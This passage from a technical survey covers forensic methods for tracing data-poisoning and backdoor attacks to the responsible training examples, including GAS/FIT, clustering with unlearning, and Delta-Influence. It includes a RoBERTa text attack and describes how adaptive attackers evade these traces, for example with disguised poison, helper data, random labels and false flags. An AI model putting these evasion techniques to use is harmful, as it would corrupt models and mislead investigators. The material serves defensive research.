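TracIn and TracInCP did better because they include checkpoints from before the network had learned the zeros. Later checkpoints hardly count, however, because the gradient of the failure event also shrinks once the network is confident of its wrong answer. TracIn scores each image only when its batch comes up, and during the third pass over the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. Two nearly identical zeros could therefore receive very different TracIn scores depending on the order of the batches. TracInCP avoids this problem because it scores every image at the same checkpoints.

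### When poison has any influence to find

The penalty looks different when one follows the whole group of poisoned examples. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, add the poison to the training loss gradually, with a weight β that rises from 0 to 1:

θ(β) = argmin over θ of L(clean data; θ) + β L(poison; θ) + λΩ(θ)

The last term, Ω, penalises complex models, such as those with large weights. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on test inputs that contain the trigger against β. The faster the loss falls, the more easily the model learns the backdoor. The slope of the curve is the sum of the influence-function values of all poisoned examples on all those test inputs.

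Cinà and colleagues measure the slope at β = 0, before the model has learned anything from the poison, but an investigator has to work with the failed model, at β = 1. A flexible model learns the backdoor at a low β, after which there is little loss left to reduce and the curve flattens. The summed influence at β = 1 can therefore be close to zero even though the poison completely changed the model's behaviour.

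A larger share of poison, a larger or more visible trigger, and a more complex model each made the curves steeper. With simple classifiers trained on pairs of classes, Cinà and colleagues found settings at which the model classified clean images accurately but barely learned the backdoor. Most of these settings had a strong penalty on complexity, and there were fewer of them when the trigger was larger. An attacker can therefore plant examples that have almost no effect on the model, and ranking such examples low is not an error.

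Deep networks also varied in how often the attack succeeded. With 5% poison and 10 passes over a ten-class photo dataset, ResNet-18 gave the attacker's answer on 42% of the triggered images. The larger ResNet-50 did so on 81% after 50 passes. With 15% poison, both networks did so on 88% to 95%, whether they trained for 10 passes or 50. The slope predicted these differences poorly. Because the influence formula is unstable for deep networks, Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by training with a small β and comparing the losses. On a scale from −1 to 1, the estimates with the smallest β all lay between 0.995 and 1.

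### Dividing each gradient by its length

Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the penalty by replacing each gradient with a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. They call this renormalisation. Applied to TracInCP, it gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(z) = Σᵢ (ηᵢ/b) × [∇L_z(θᵢ) · ∇F(θᵢ)] / [‖∇L_z(θᵢ)‖ ‖∇F(θᵢ)‖]

As before, F is the loss on the failure event, and the sum runs over the saved checkpoints θᵢ with learning rates ηᵢ. The batch size b is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

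In an invented case with two parameters, the failure event has the gradient (0.6, 0.8), a poisoned zero has (0.0003, 0.0004) and a clean photograph has (2, −1). The dot product with the failure event is 0.0005 for the zero and 0.4 for the photograph, so TracInCP scores the photograph 800 times higher. The cosine is 1 for the zero and 0.18 for the photograph, which reverses their order.

For influence functions, only the training example's gradient needs rescaling, because the failure event's gradient multiplies every score by the same factor. Representer points keep only the sign of ∂ℓ/∂a. All four methods improved in the experiment with the zeros:

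| Method | AUPRC, plain | AUPRC, renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.029 | 0.215 |
| Representer points | 0.030 | 0.778 |
| TracIn | 0.140 | 0.617 |
| TracInCP | 0.309 | 0.977 (GAS) |

Dividing by the full length of the gradient corrects for differences in the second factor as well as in the loss. To correct for the loss alone, Hammoudeh and Lowd divided the training gradients in TracInCP by the size of ∂ℓ/∂a. This raised the AUPRC to 0.998, which is good evidence that the low-loss penalty caused the failure. GAS did better on a large text model, where the second factor varies more.

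Influence functions remained weak even after the repair. They use only the model's final parameters, and Hammoudeh and Lowd had to tune the Hessian calculation to keep it from diverging on deep networks.

Dividing the whole network's gradient by a single length can hide an effect in the middle layers. In a ResNet9 with a backdoor, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the failure event's gradient. GAS-L, the layerwise version, divides each layer's part of the gradient by that part's own length. Each layer then contributes its own cosine, so a small layer with large gradients can no longer dominate the score.

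Renormalisation also helped when there was no attacker. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose test images that networks sometimes misclassified, removed the training images with the highest scores and retrained. Removing images by renormalised score raised the error rate on the chosen image at least as much as removing them by plain score, at every share of data removed up to 30%. Retraining therefore supports the renormalised rankings, even though the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing one example.

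### An earlier correction

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) had already noticed in *RelatIF* that influence functions favour examples with high loss. They wanted to explain a model's predictions to its users, but the same few outliers kept appearing as explanations for unrelated predictions. In a CIFAR-10 network, only 4,869 distinct training images appeared among the five most influential for each of 10,000 test images. The network gave their labels an average probability of 0.511.

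Their solution starts from a restricted question. If changing the weight of one training example may move the parameters only a fixed small distance, which example changes the test loss most? The answer is the example with the largest value, ignoring sign, of

∇F(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ*) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ*)‖

RelatIF divides the influence of a training example z by the length of the parameter change that z causes, so an outlier that moves the whole model loses its advantage. A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses instead, dividing by the square root of the example's self-influence. With RelatIF, the pool in the CIFAR-10 experiment grew to 26,430 images with an average probability of 0.928.

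RelatIF and renormalisation serve the same purpose, but RelatIF divides by the length of H⁻¹∇L_z, which requires a separate Hessian calculation for every training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this computationally intractable, although Barshan and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 by approximating the Hessian. RelatIF also uses only the final parameters, so unlike GAS, it cannot use early checkpoints.

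Neither correction suits every task. Barshan and colleagues point out that someone debugging a model may want to see examples with high loss. A lone mislabeled photograph usually has a high loss, and renormalisation discards that information. Renormalisation would also make it impossible to rank examples by self-influence, as Garima and colleagues did to find wrong labels, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1 and every example would get the same score.

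Cosine scores are now common in work on language models, partly because they also keep long answers from dominating the ranking through the length of their gradients. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses them for this reason, according to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026). *Influcoder* (2026) uses the same score, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares unit-length gradients with raw ones and with gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser.

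### Finding the target when nobody has reported a failure

A trace normally begins with a failure, but Hammoudeh and Lowd also designed a procedure, FIT, for an operator who suspects that one of a set of test inputs is the target of an attack. In *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Hammoudeh (2023) calls FIT a forensic defence because the target can reveal what the attacker wanted.

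FIT computes the GAS score of every training example for every test input under suspicion. For an ordinary input, the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For a target, the poisoned examples form a separate clump far above the rest. FIT looks for that clump by converting each score v into an anomaly score:

σ = (v − median) / Q

The usual choices are the mean and the standard deviation, but a single extreme score can shift either by any amount. The median and Q stay reliable as long as fewer than about half of the scores are corrupted. To compute Q, one sorts the differences between all pairs of scores, takes the one about a quarter of the way up, and multiplies it by 2.22. For bell-shaped data, the result matches the standard deviation.

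FIT then ranks the test inputs by their κ-th largest anomaly score. With κ = 10, an input needs about ten unusually influential training examples to rank high, so one odd photograph is not enough. This also makes attacks with fewer than κ poisoned examples much harder to detect.

Once FIT has chosen a likely target, it removes every training example whose anomaly score for that target exceeds a cut-off, and retrains the network. If the network still gives the suspicious answer, FIT recomputes the scores and repeats the process, gradually lowering the cut-off, until the answer changes. An investigator who already has a failure event can skip the search for a target and start with the removal.

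### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two backdoors and two attacks without a trigger:

- The speech backdoor is a burst of white noise at the start of a recording. It makes the network hear a spoken digit as the next one up. Between 21 and 28 poisoned recordings accompany 3,000 clean ones.
- The vision backdoor changes one pixel, four pixels or the whole image slightly. It uses 150 poisoned images in a training set of 10,000.
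- The text attack makes RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, misjudge whether one particular film review is positive. It adds 50 poisoned reviews to 67,349 clean ones.
- The clean-label vision attack aims at one unaltered photograph. Its 50 poisoned images, in a training set of 25,000, surround the target in the network's internal representation.

They first assumed that the investigator knew the target and measured how well each method ranked the poisoned examples. The table gives the lowest and highest average AUPRC across each attack's variants, such as different digits or film reviews.

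| Attack | Influence functions | TracInCP | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.35–0.85 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Vision backdoor | 0.04–0.17 | 0.26–0.81 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Text | 0.002–0.007 | 0.01–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Clean-label vision | 0.07–0.15 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.85–0.96 |

Plain scores sometimes worked. On the speech backdoor, influence functions were often useful and beat TracInCP for several digits. But an investigator could not have known in advance whether plain scores would work, and GAS was better in every case. The improvement was largest for text, where influence functions were close to useless.

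GAS needs the checkpoints. With only the final parameters, its AUPRC on three variants of the clean-label attack dropped from 0.89–0.96 to 0.60–0.84, though it stayed above 0.88 on the text attack. The calculation is also slow. A single trace of the text model took almost eight hours on one Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics card, or two and a half hours per trace when the card processed five at once.

FIT found the targets almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text attack. In the clean-label attack, where one of 451 photographs was the target, FIT with GAS usually ranked the target first. With GAS-L, its average AUPRCs were much lower, between 0.33 and 0.62.

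The next table shows what the removal procedure took out when it started from one known target.

| Attack | Success rate before | Poison removed (GAS / GAS-L) | Clean data removed (GAS / GAS-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% / 98.1% | 0.07% / 0.17% |
| Vision backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% / 92.3% | 0.50% / 0.73% |
| Text | 97.9% | 99.6% / 99.9% | 0.02% / 0.03% |
| Clean-label vision | 77.9% | 65.1% / 58.6% | 0.02% / 0.03% |

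Afterwards, the attack success rate on the chosen target was zero in every case, but this means little because the procedure removes data until the attack on that target fails. More impressively, average accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the backdoors also weakened on inputs the procedure had not used. With GAS, the speech backdoor's success rate across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the vision backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

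The small percentages of clean data that GAS removed still matter to anyone who wants to accuse a supplier. For the vision backdoor, GAS removed on average about 131 poisoned images and 49 clean ones, so more than a quarter of the removed images were clean. For the speech backdoor, it removed about 25 poisoned recordings and 2 clean ones.

GAS had the opposite problem with the clean-label attack, leaving about a third of the poison in the training data, and almost two thirds for one pair of classes. Removing the rest still stopped the attack, because it needed most of its 50 images to work. Partial removal is therefore enough to repair the model, but may not be enough to find every supplier. The ranking was good, with an AUPRC of at least 0.85, so much of the shortfall probably comes from stopping as soon as the answer changed. An investigator could continue down the list, but would make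 more false accusations.

### Attackers who know about the method

An attacker who expects GAS can try to build poison with a low score. Hammoudeh and Lowd simulated this with the clean-label attack, on which their method had done worst. The attacker trained a copy of the network, estimated the GAS scores from its checkpoints and searched for poisoned images that were both effective and low-scoring. Average AUPRC for finding the poison fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and for finding the target it fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

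Making the attack succeed conflicts with keeping the poison's influence score low. Poison of this kind works by making the network represent it much like the target, and similar representations tend to produce similar gradients. When the attacker put ten times as much weight on a low score, the attack success rate fell from 63.1% to 4.8%.

This evidence of robustness is limited. The search needed at least 12 times as much graphics memory as the ordinary attack, so Hammoudeh and Lowd could use only 40 poisoned images and four checkpoints. Those restrictions alone cut the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%, and an attacker with better hardware might do more damage. The removal step also found less of the adapted poison, between 17.5% and 85% of it depending on the classes.

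For backdoors with a fixed trigger, the attacker tried a simpler evasion, scoring 2,000 candidate images on a copy of the network and planting the 150 that looked least influential. Even though the attacker knew the network's random starting parameters, GAS had an AUPRC of at least 0.925, compared with 0.997 when the planted images were chosen at random.

An attacker can also trick the removal procedure into deleting clean data. In one vision backdoor, the trigger makes the network classify cars as dogs. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger on a photograph of a real dog. The network correctly classifies it as a dog, but the poison strongly supports that prediction, so FIT may mistake the photograph for a target. It then deletes training data until the network no longer classifies the photograph as a dog. In the experiments, this removed between 28% and 51% of the clean data and lowered accuracy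 by 6 to 21 percentage points. FIT mistook such photographs for targets in roughly 5% to 20% of cases, depending on the trigger, and a persistent attacker could keep trying. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend that a person check the true label of a suspected target before any removal begins, and that the procedure stop for human review once it has deleted more than a set amount of data.

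## Can the poison be found as a group instead of one example at a time?

Shan and colleagues named the poison traceback problem and built the first system to solve it. They first tried influence functions, but precision and recall both stayed below 69% for a CIFAR-10 network with a *BadNets* backdoor. They blame the group effect, which hides the contribution of each poisoned example. For ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. GAS, which appeared in the same year, corrects the individual scores. Shan and colleagues gave up on individual scores, and their system instead discards clusters of innocent examples until only the poison is left.

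The investigator only has to learn whether the failure persists without each cluster, which is much easier than measuring how much each example contributed. The method requires the trained network, all of its training data, the training settings and one failure event, but no checkpoints or guess about the type of attack. The attacker may control up to half of the training data, but not the training itself.

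### Discarding innocent clusters

The procedure starts by describing each training example by how the network would change if it forgot that example. Shan and colleagues replace the example's label with a "null" label that gives every class the same probability, which would be 10% each for ten classes. They then compute the gradient of the loss for the last layer only:

g(x) = ∇L(x, null; θ*)

Here θ* stands for the parameters of the trained network. In a standard last layer, each class has one weight for each activation f_j(x) in the layer before. With K classes, the gradient for the weight that links activation j to class k is

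(p_k − 1/K) × f_j(x)

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. The example's own label does not appear in this formula, so it matters only through what the network has learned from it. The null label also avoids the low-loss penalty. If the network gives a poisoned image's label a probability of 99.99%, the first factor for that class has a size of 0.0001 in an ordinary gradient but about 0.9 in this one.

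Shan and colleagues expect these gradients to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Forgetting poison should move the network towards parameters at which the attack fails, while forgetting clean data should move it back towards its untrained state. For large networks, they keep only a random 1% of the last layer's gradient entries. The exact share made little difference for a backdoor in an ImageNet network, where precision was 98.9% with 0.1% of the entries and 99.2% with 5%.

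A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then splits the examples into two clusters by placing two centres and assigning each example to the nearer one. The investigator takes one of the clusters, C, and makes the network forget it. Retraining from scratch would be slow, and so would the unlearning methods that companies use to honour privacy requests, which also get worse as the number of deleted examples grows. Shan and colleagues instead fine-tune the existing network to be uninformative about C while staying accurate on everything else:

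θ⁻ = argmin over θ of Σ L(x, null; θ) over C + Σ L(x, y; θ) over the rest of the training data

They call this functional unlearning. It carries no guarantee that the result matches a network trained without C. As before, F is the loss on the failure event. The investigator discards C as innocent if

F(θ⁻) ≤ F(θ*)

In other words, the network is at least as confident of the wrong answer as it was before. The next round splits only the examples that remain, but every unlearning test starts from the original network and the full training set. When the investigator can't split or discard any more examples, the ones left are the suspected poison.

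The test is easy to interpret because the losses differ so much. The table gives the average loss on the failure event for two attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, with the probability of the wrong answer in brackets. The second attack, Bullseye Polytope, is a clean-label attack on a single photograph.

| Attack | Original network | After unlearning an innocent cluster | After unlearning the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
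| BadNets | 0.09 (91%) | 0.02 (98%) | 6.91 (0.1%) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 0.61 (54%) | 0.39 (68%) | 8.81 (0.01%) |

Unlearning a clean cluster makes the network more confident of the wrong answer, presumably because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining training data. Part of the change may come from the extra training, since fine-tuning keeps fitting the poisoned images to their labels. Unlearning the poison raises the loss on the wrong answer to 6.91, which is more than the null label alone would produce. A network that had no information about the image would give the wrong answer a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3, so at 6.91 the network has probably gone back to recognising the object.

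### What the supporting theorems prove

Shan and colleagues support the condition with two theorems about the mix of clean and poisoned data. Let α be the clean share of the training data before the investigator removes a cluster, and α⁻ the clean share afterwards. The first theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so that each network is the best possible one for its own mix. Neither network can then do better on the other's mix than the network trained on it, and combining these two inequalities gives

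(α − α⁻) × (poison loss before − poison loss after) ≥ 0

The poison loss is the average loss on inputs that use the attack. If it falls when the cluster is removed, the second factor is positive, so the clean share cannot have risen. The remaining data therefore has at least as high a proportion of poison as the full set.

The second theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent on a finite dataset and allows for some error in training. It assumes that the loss is convex, which is not true of deep networks. Its threshold also depends on α − α⁻, the quantity the investigator is trying to learn about, so nobody could calculate it in practice.

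Neither theorem shows that a discarded cluster is free of poison. If 10% of the data is poisoned, a cluster with 5% poison could pass the test, because removing it raises the proportion of poison in the rest. The theorems also concern retraining and the average over many attack inputs, whereas the investigator fine-tunes a network and has only one failure event. The system therefore relies on the clustering to produce almost entirely clean clusters, and Shan and colleagues report that it did so in practice.

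The first theorem is also stated for the case in which the poison loss stays the same, but the product is then zero whatever the two shares are, so the proof doesn't establish the result for that case. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows why this case matters. It proves that if a single network can fit the clean and the poisoned data equally well, every mixture of the two has the same set of best networks. A network can easily do this when the poison is a backdoor, because clean images do not contain the trigger. An investigator who removed half the poison and retrained perfectly would then see no change in the loss, and the condition would classify the removed half as clean.

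Functional unlearning is less exposed to this problem than exact retraining, because it does more than leave the poison out. It actively trains the network to be unsure about the images in the cluster. Rose and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which only poisoned data contains the trigger. Suppose the network answers a triggered image with the attacker's label with probability q, and the investigator unlearns a share s of the poison. The probability then becomes

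q + s × (1/K − q)

With ten classes and q = 1, unlearning half the poison lowers the probability to 55% and raises the loss from 0 to 0.6. Even unlearning a tenth of the poison raises the loss to 0.09. So a crude approximation to retraining can reveal scattered poison that exact retraining would miss.

### Results on six attacks

Shan and colleagues tested three dirty-label and three clean-label attacks. The dirty-label attacks are BadNets, Trojan (which optimises its trigger), and a physical backdoor triggered by eyeglasses worn by the person in the photograph. Among the clean-label attacks, Bullseye Polytope surrounds its target photograph with poison examples in the network's internal representation, and Witches' Brew aligns the poison's gradients with the target's. The third plants a backdoor in a malware detector so that it classifies malicious programs as harmless. Each row of the table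 averages 1,000 failure events.

| Attack | Dataset | Poison rate | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | Wenger Face | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
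| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

These are excellent results. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, a trace flags about 25 of the 45,000 clean images and 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned ones. But all the dirty-label results come from a poison rate of 10%, which is very high, 200 times the rate at which *Narcissus* works. The clean-label results are more reassuring. Bullseye Polytope poisoned 0.01% of CIFAR-10, or five images, and average precision was still 98.4%.

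Clean-label poison was harder to separate because it is close to clean images of the same class. Tracing Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 took 10.7 rounds of splitting and discarding on average, compared with 3.2 for BadNets.

Shan and colleagues think most of the poison their trace missed had not worked. For the physical backdoor, they removed the poisoned photographs that the trace had missed and retrained the model. The attack success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random. For Bullseye Polytope, they let the attacker alter each image more strongly, and the attack's success rate rose from 29% to 98% while the trace's recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%.

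*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) warns that retraining a network after an incomplete clean-up can bring the trigger back. A recall of 98.9% on CIFAR-10 leaves about 55 poisoned images in the data. These may be too weak to restore the backdoor, but Shan and colleagues did not test this by retraining on the data left after a trace.

All the runtimes are for one machine with a single Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Clustering took 83% of the time for Trojan, the slowest trace, and spreading the work over five machines cut it from 209 minutes to about 50.

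### Comparison with adapted defences

No traceback system existed for comparison, so Shan and colleagues adapted four defences that pick out suspicious training data. Two of them, Spectral Signature and Neural Cleanse, were designed for backdoors. Spectral Signature looks for examples with unusual internal representations. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger, and the researchers then searched the training data for images that activate the network in much the same way.

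Spectral Signature and Neural Cleanse both worked well on BadNets and Trojan, with precision between 91% and 99% and recall between 90% and 97%. Spectral Signature fell to 43.2% precision and 67.4% recall on the physical backdoor, and to 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall on the malware backdoor. Neural Cleanse found no trigger for either of these two backdoors, so it scored zero.

For Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, Shan and colleagues adapted two detectors that look for outliers in the network's representations, Deep k-NN and L2-Norm. Precision ranged from 34.5% to 57.9% and recall from 42.8% to 79.6%. At most 1% of the data was poison, so flagging examples at random would have a precision of at most 1%. Shan and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing the results as similar to random guessing. The detectors were useful for narrowing a search, but far too inaccurate to support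 an accusation.

### Attempts to defeat the clustering

An attacker who knows about the system can try to spoil the separation between poisoned and clean gradients. Shan and colleagues gave their simulated attacker read access to all the training data and details of the network and the traceback method. The attacker could change each input value by up to 10%, and could also choose the trigger freely. They tried the following countermeasures on all the attacks except the physical and malware backdoors:

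- **Disguising:** The attacker alters each poisoned image so that its null-label gradient moves closer to that of a clean image.
- **Helper data:** The attacker adds harmless images whose gradients fill the gap between the poison and the clean data.
- **Splitting:** The attacker pushes the poison into two groups with different gradients, in the hope that the investigator will find only one.
- **Overlapping attacks:** The attacker plants two triggers for the same wrong label and puts both on the attack input.

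The table shows the most extreme version of the first three that still left the attack with some success.

| Countermeasure | Attack | Attack success, before and after | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | Trojan | 99.5% → 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Disguising | Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 8.7% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| 10,000 helper images | Trojan | 99.8% → 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
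| 10 helper images | Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 13.1% | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Splitting | Trojan | 99.8% → 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

When the attacker increased the disguising or the helper data, the attack failed completely long before either one hid it. The helper images still lowered precision by 5.7 percentage points for Trojan and 4.1 for Bullseye Polytope, more than the "less than 4%" that Shan and colleagues give as the worst case.

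Splitting barely weakened the Trojan attack, but it didn't help the attacker much either. The distance between the two groups stopped growing after a point, probably because all the images share one trigger and one goal. The triggerless attacks depend on careful placement of the poison, so splitting quickly made them fail. Precision and recall stayed above 98.4% when attacks overlapped, because two triggers with the same target label produce similar gradients and end up in one cluster.

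They also tested TaCT, an existing attack whose trigger works only on certain kinds of image. TaCT's poison is inseparable from clean data in the network's internal representations, but the null-label gradients still separated the two, and precision and recall fell by less than 4%. Even with half the training data poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92% under every countermeasure.

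The experiments cover attackers who try to mislead the clustering. An attacker can also try to make the loss on the failure event uninformative, and this was more effective in later work.

### Telling poison from ordinary error

An investigator can use the same procedure to check whether poison caused the failure at all. Ordinary errors and evasion attacks depend on fine details of what the network has learned, and unlearning any large part of the training data should disturb those details. Shan and colleagues therefore expect the loss on the failure event to rise whichever of the first two clusters the network unlearns. If the investigator can discard neither cluster in the first round, they end the trace and conclude that poison was not the cause.

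The procedure was tested on 2,000 inputs from four evasion attacks and on 500 ordinary errors, spread over five datasets, and it attributed none of them to poison. It could also miss real poison, because an attacker who spread the poison over both clusters would get the same result as an innocent error. The high recall in the main experiments suggests that this seldom happened there.

In a later check, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, measure how strongly each participant in a shared training run pushed the network towards the wrong answer on the failure event. They then repeat the measurement for an unrelated input to which they assign the same label. If the two results are similar, they conclude that nothing in the training data was aimed specifically at the failure event and treat it as an ordinary error.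 The check correctly classified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors, attributing the remaining ordinary error to poison.

### Framing an innocent supplier

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a "false flag" could mislead their check for poison. To frame a supplier, an attacker would need an input whose wrong answer persists when the network unlearns everyone else's data but disappears when it unlearns the supplier's. The trace would then wrongly identify the supplier's innocent data as the poison. Shan and colleagues did not test this, but they expect such an input to be hard to construct because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to solve a harder optimisation problem than in an ordinary evasion attack.

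Later work has mostly set the problem aside too. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports a failure is honest. They note that a malicious client could try to incriminate someone, and they suggest cryptographic commitments as a safeguard. Jia and colleagues leave specially crafted failure events to future work. More generally, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) finds that research on attribution rarely considers participants who manipulate the scores.

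Some evidence suggests that individual influence scores can be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and Deng (2024) studied people who are paid for data according to its measured influence. In one type of attack, these contributors raised their payments by 185% to 643% by submitting altered examples. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), whoever trains the network can replace it with one that is just as accurate on test data but gives chosen examples the influence scores the trainer wants. This would matter in a dispute between a company and its data vendor, because the company usually controls the network. Neither attack targeted clustering, and raising one's own score for money is different from raising a rival's. But both are reasons for someone other than the network's owner to repeat a trace before anyone acts on it.

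### Later tests of clustering and unlearning

Jia and colleagues reran the whole system under less favourable conditions. They drew 20,431 training images from CIFAR-10 so that some classes were much larger than others, put a trigger on 10% of the images, and chose one of the larger classes as the attacker's label. The trace flagged all of the roughly 2,000 poisoned images but also about 3,500 clean ones (18.9% of the clean images), so its precision was only 37%. GAS scores combined with a clustering step did about as badly, flagging 19.1% of the clean images.

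Clean images of the attacker's class are a likely cause, because they also push the network towards that label. The null-label gradient may not help much. The network confidently gives the same label to the poisoned images and to clean images of that class, so the first factor in their gradients is almost identical and only the activations can separate them. Jia and colleagues again used a second input with the attacker's label but no trigger. Clean images of the class push the network towards the label on both inputs, while poison mainly affects the failure event. With random noise as the second input, this method flagged 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poison. With a real image, it flagged 0.2% and missed none.

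This is the most serious challenge to the original results, because real datasets are often unbalanced. But it comes from a single experiment with one trigger, on a different network from the one Shan and colleagues used.

Rose and colleagues tested the unlearning step without the clustering. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten data owners, one to four of them malicious, and made the network unlearn each owner's data in turn. They compared this with their own method, which averages each owner's highest GAS scores. For BadNets, unlearning always ranked the malicious owners first, but a cut-off meant to flag 0.1% of innocent owners flagged up to 2.5% of them. When the network gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, the loss is so small that unlearning harmless data can change it by several orders of magnitude.

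Unlearning had mixed results on clean-label attacks. It identified only 25% of lone malicious owners in the Witches' Brew attack, and none when there were four. In Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, it identified 79% of lone malicious owners, compared with 35% for the gradient method.

They then designed an attack against unlearning by giving many of the poisoned images random labels. The network then has low confidence on any image with the trigger, and the null label can barely lower it further. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of 20% and the other nine classes share the rest. Unlearning all the poison might lower that probability to 10%, which raises the loss only from 1.6 to 2.3. In a second variant, the trigger shifts every class to a different wrong class, so that unlearning clean data can also disturb the attack.

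Rose and colleagues scored each ranking by the reciprocal of the malicious owner's position, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. With one malicious owner, unlearning averaged 0.65 against the random labels and 0.32 against both tricks together. A random ranking of the ten owners would average 0.29. The gradient method scored above 0.99 in both cases.

Shan and colleagues cluster the data before unlearning any, so these experiments do not show that the same tricks would defeat the full system. But random labels could affect the clustering too. If the network is unsure about the poisoned images, every p_k is close to 1/K, so the null-label gradients for those images shrink towards zero.

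Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, keep the clustering but drop the unlearning. From the training images labelled with the class the network wrongly predicted, they select those whose internal representations are closest to the misclassified image's and split them into two clusters. They presume that the cluster with its centre nearer to the misclassified image is the poison. On the Bullseye Polytope attack, they report 99% precision and 95% recall.

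This method takes much less computation than unlearning, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiments cover one attack on one dataset, with 10% or 20% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.01% in the tests by Shan and colleagues. The attack also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images to 36.7%, so the owner would have noticed the damage without any failure event. The paper is also inconsistent about its central rule, since the equations select the nearer cluster as poison and the printed algorithm selects the farther one. More fundamentally, the method always labels one of the two clusters as poison, so without an unlearning test it cannot clear both when the failure was an ordinary error.

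Researchers have also questioned whether poison forensics extends beyond classifiers. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) argues that existing methods do not carry over to code-completion models, partly because nobody keeps the gradients from training. The missing gradients would not stop the system of Shan and colleagues, which computes its own from the finished network. The computation needed for unlearning might, since the investigator would have to fine-tune the model on its whole training set for every cluster tested. For systems that answer from a database of documents, *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a language model to trace the poison instead.

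## Can altering the test input expose the poisoned examples?

Jia and colleagues found poison by comparing influence on the failure event with influence on an unrelated input. The second input can also be an altered copy of the failing one. The investigator scores every training image for its influence on the misread stop sign, changes the photograph so that it still shows a stop sign but the sticker no longer causes the error, and scores the images again. Clean images should score about the same as before, so the investigator can find the stickered ones by looking for a large drop.

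### Influence collapse

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, built a tracing method for image classifiers on this idea. It requires the trained network, the training data and one failure event, but no guess about the type of attack. The investigator makes several altered copies of the failing input, changing the image and the label attached to it. For each copy and each training example z, the method computes

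shift(z) = score of z on the altered input − score of z on the original input

Li and colleagues call a large negative shift an *influence collapse*. The investigator flags the training examples whose scores fall past a chosen threshold, deletes them and retrains the network. The main equation in an earlier version, *Delta-Influence* (2024), has the opposite sign from the one in its text, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

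The researchers turned to shifts in the influence scores because the scores alone were unreliable. In a workshop version, *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues report that even EK-FAC, an efficient approximation of the influence function, did not reliably connect a poisoned test input to the poisoned training data. In the 2026 version, they report the same problem for TRAK, another attribution method.

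Some training examples score high for almost any test input, as Barshan and colleagues found with outliers. This may be why the change in score can identify poisoned examples better than the original score. Suppose an odd photograph scores +5 on the original input and +4 on the altered one, while a poisoned photograph scores +3 and then −6. The odd photograph has the higher original score, but its score falls by only 1, while the poisoned photograph's falls by 9.

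The influence function is linear in the gradient of the test input, so the shift is itself an influence score. If F is the loss on the failure event and F′ the loss on the altered copy, then

shift(z) = (1/n) [∇F′(θ*) − ∇F(θ*)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ*)

Whatever the two test gradients have in common cancels out of the shift in score. The shift still depends on the training example's gradient, so the penalty on low-loss examples shrinks it along with the score.

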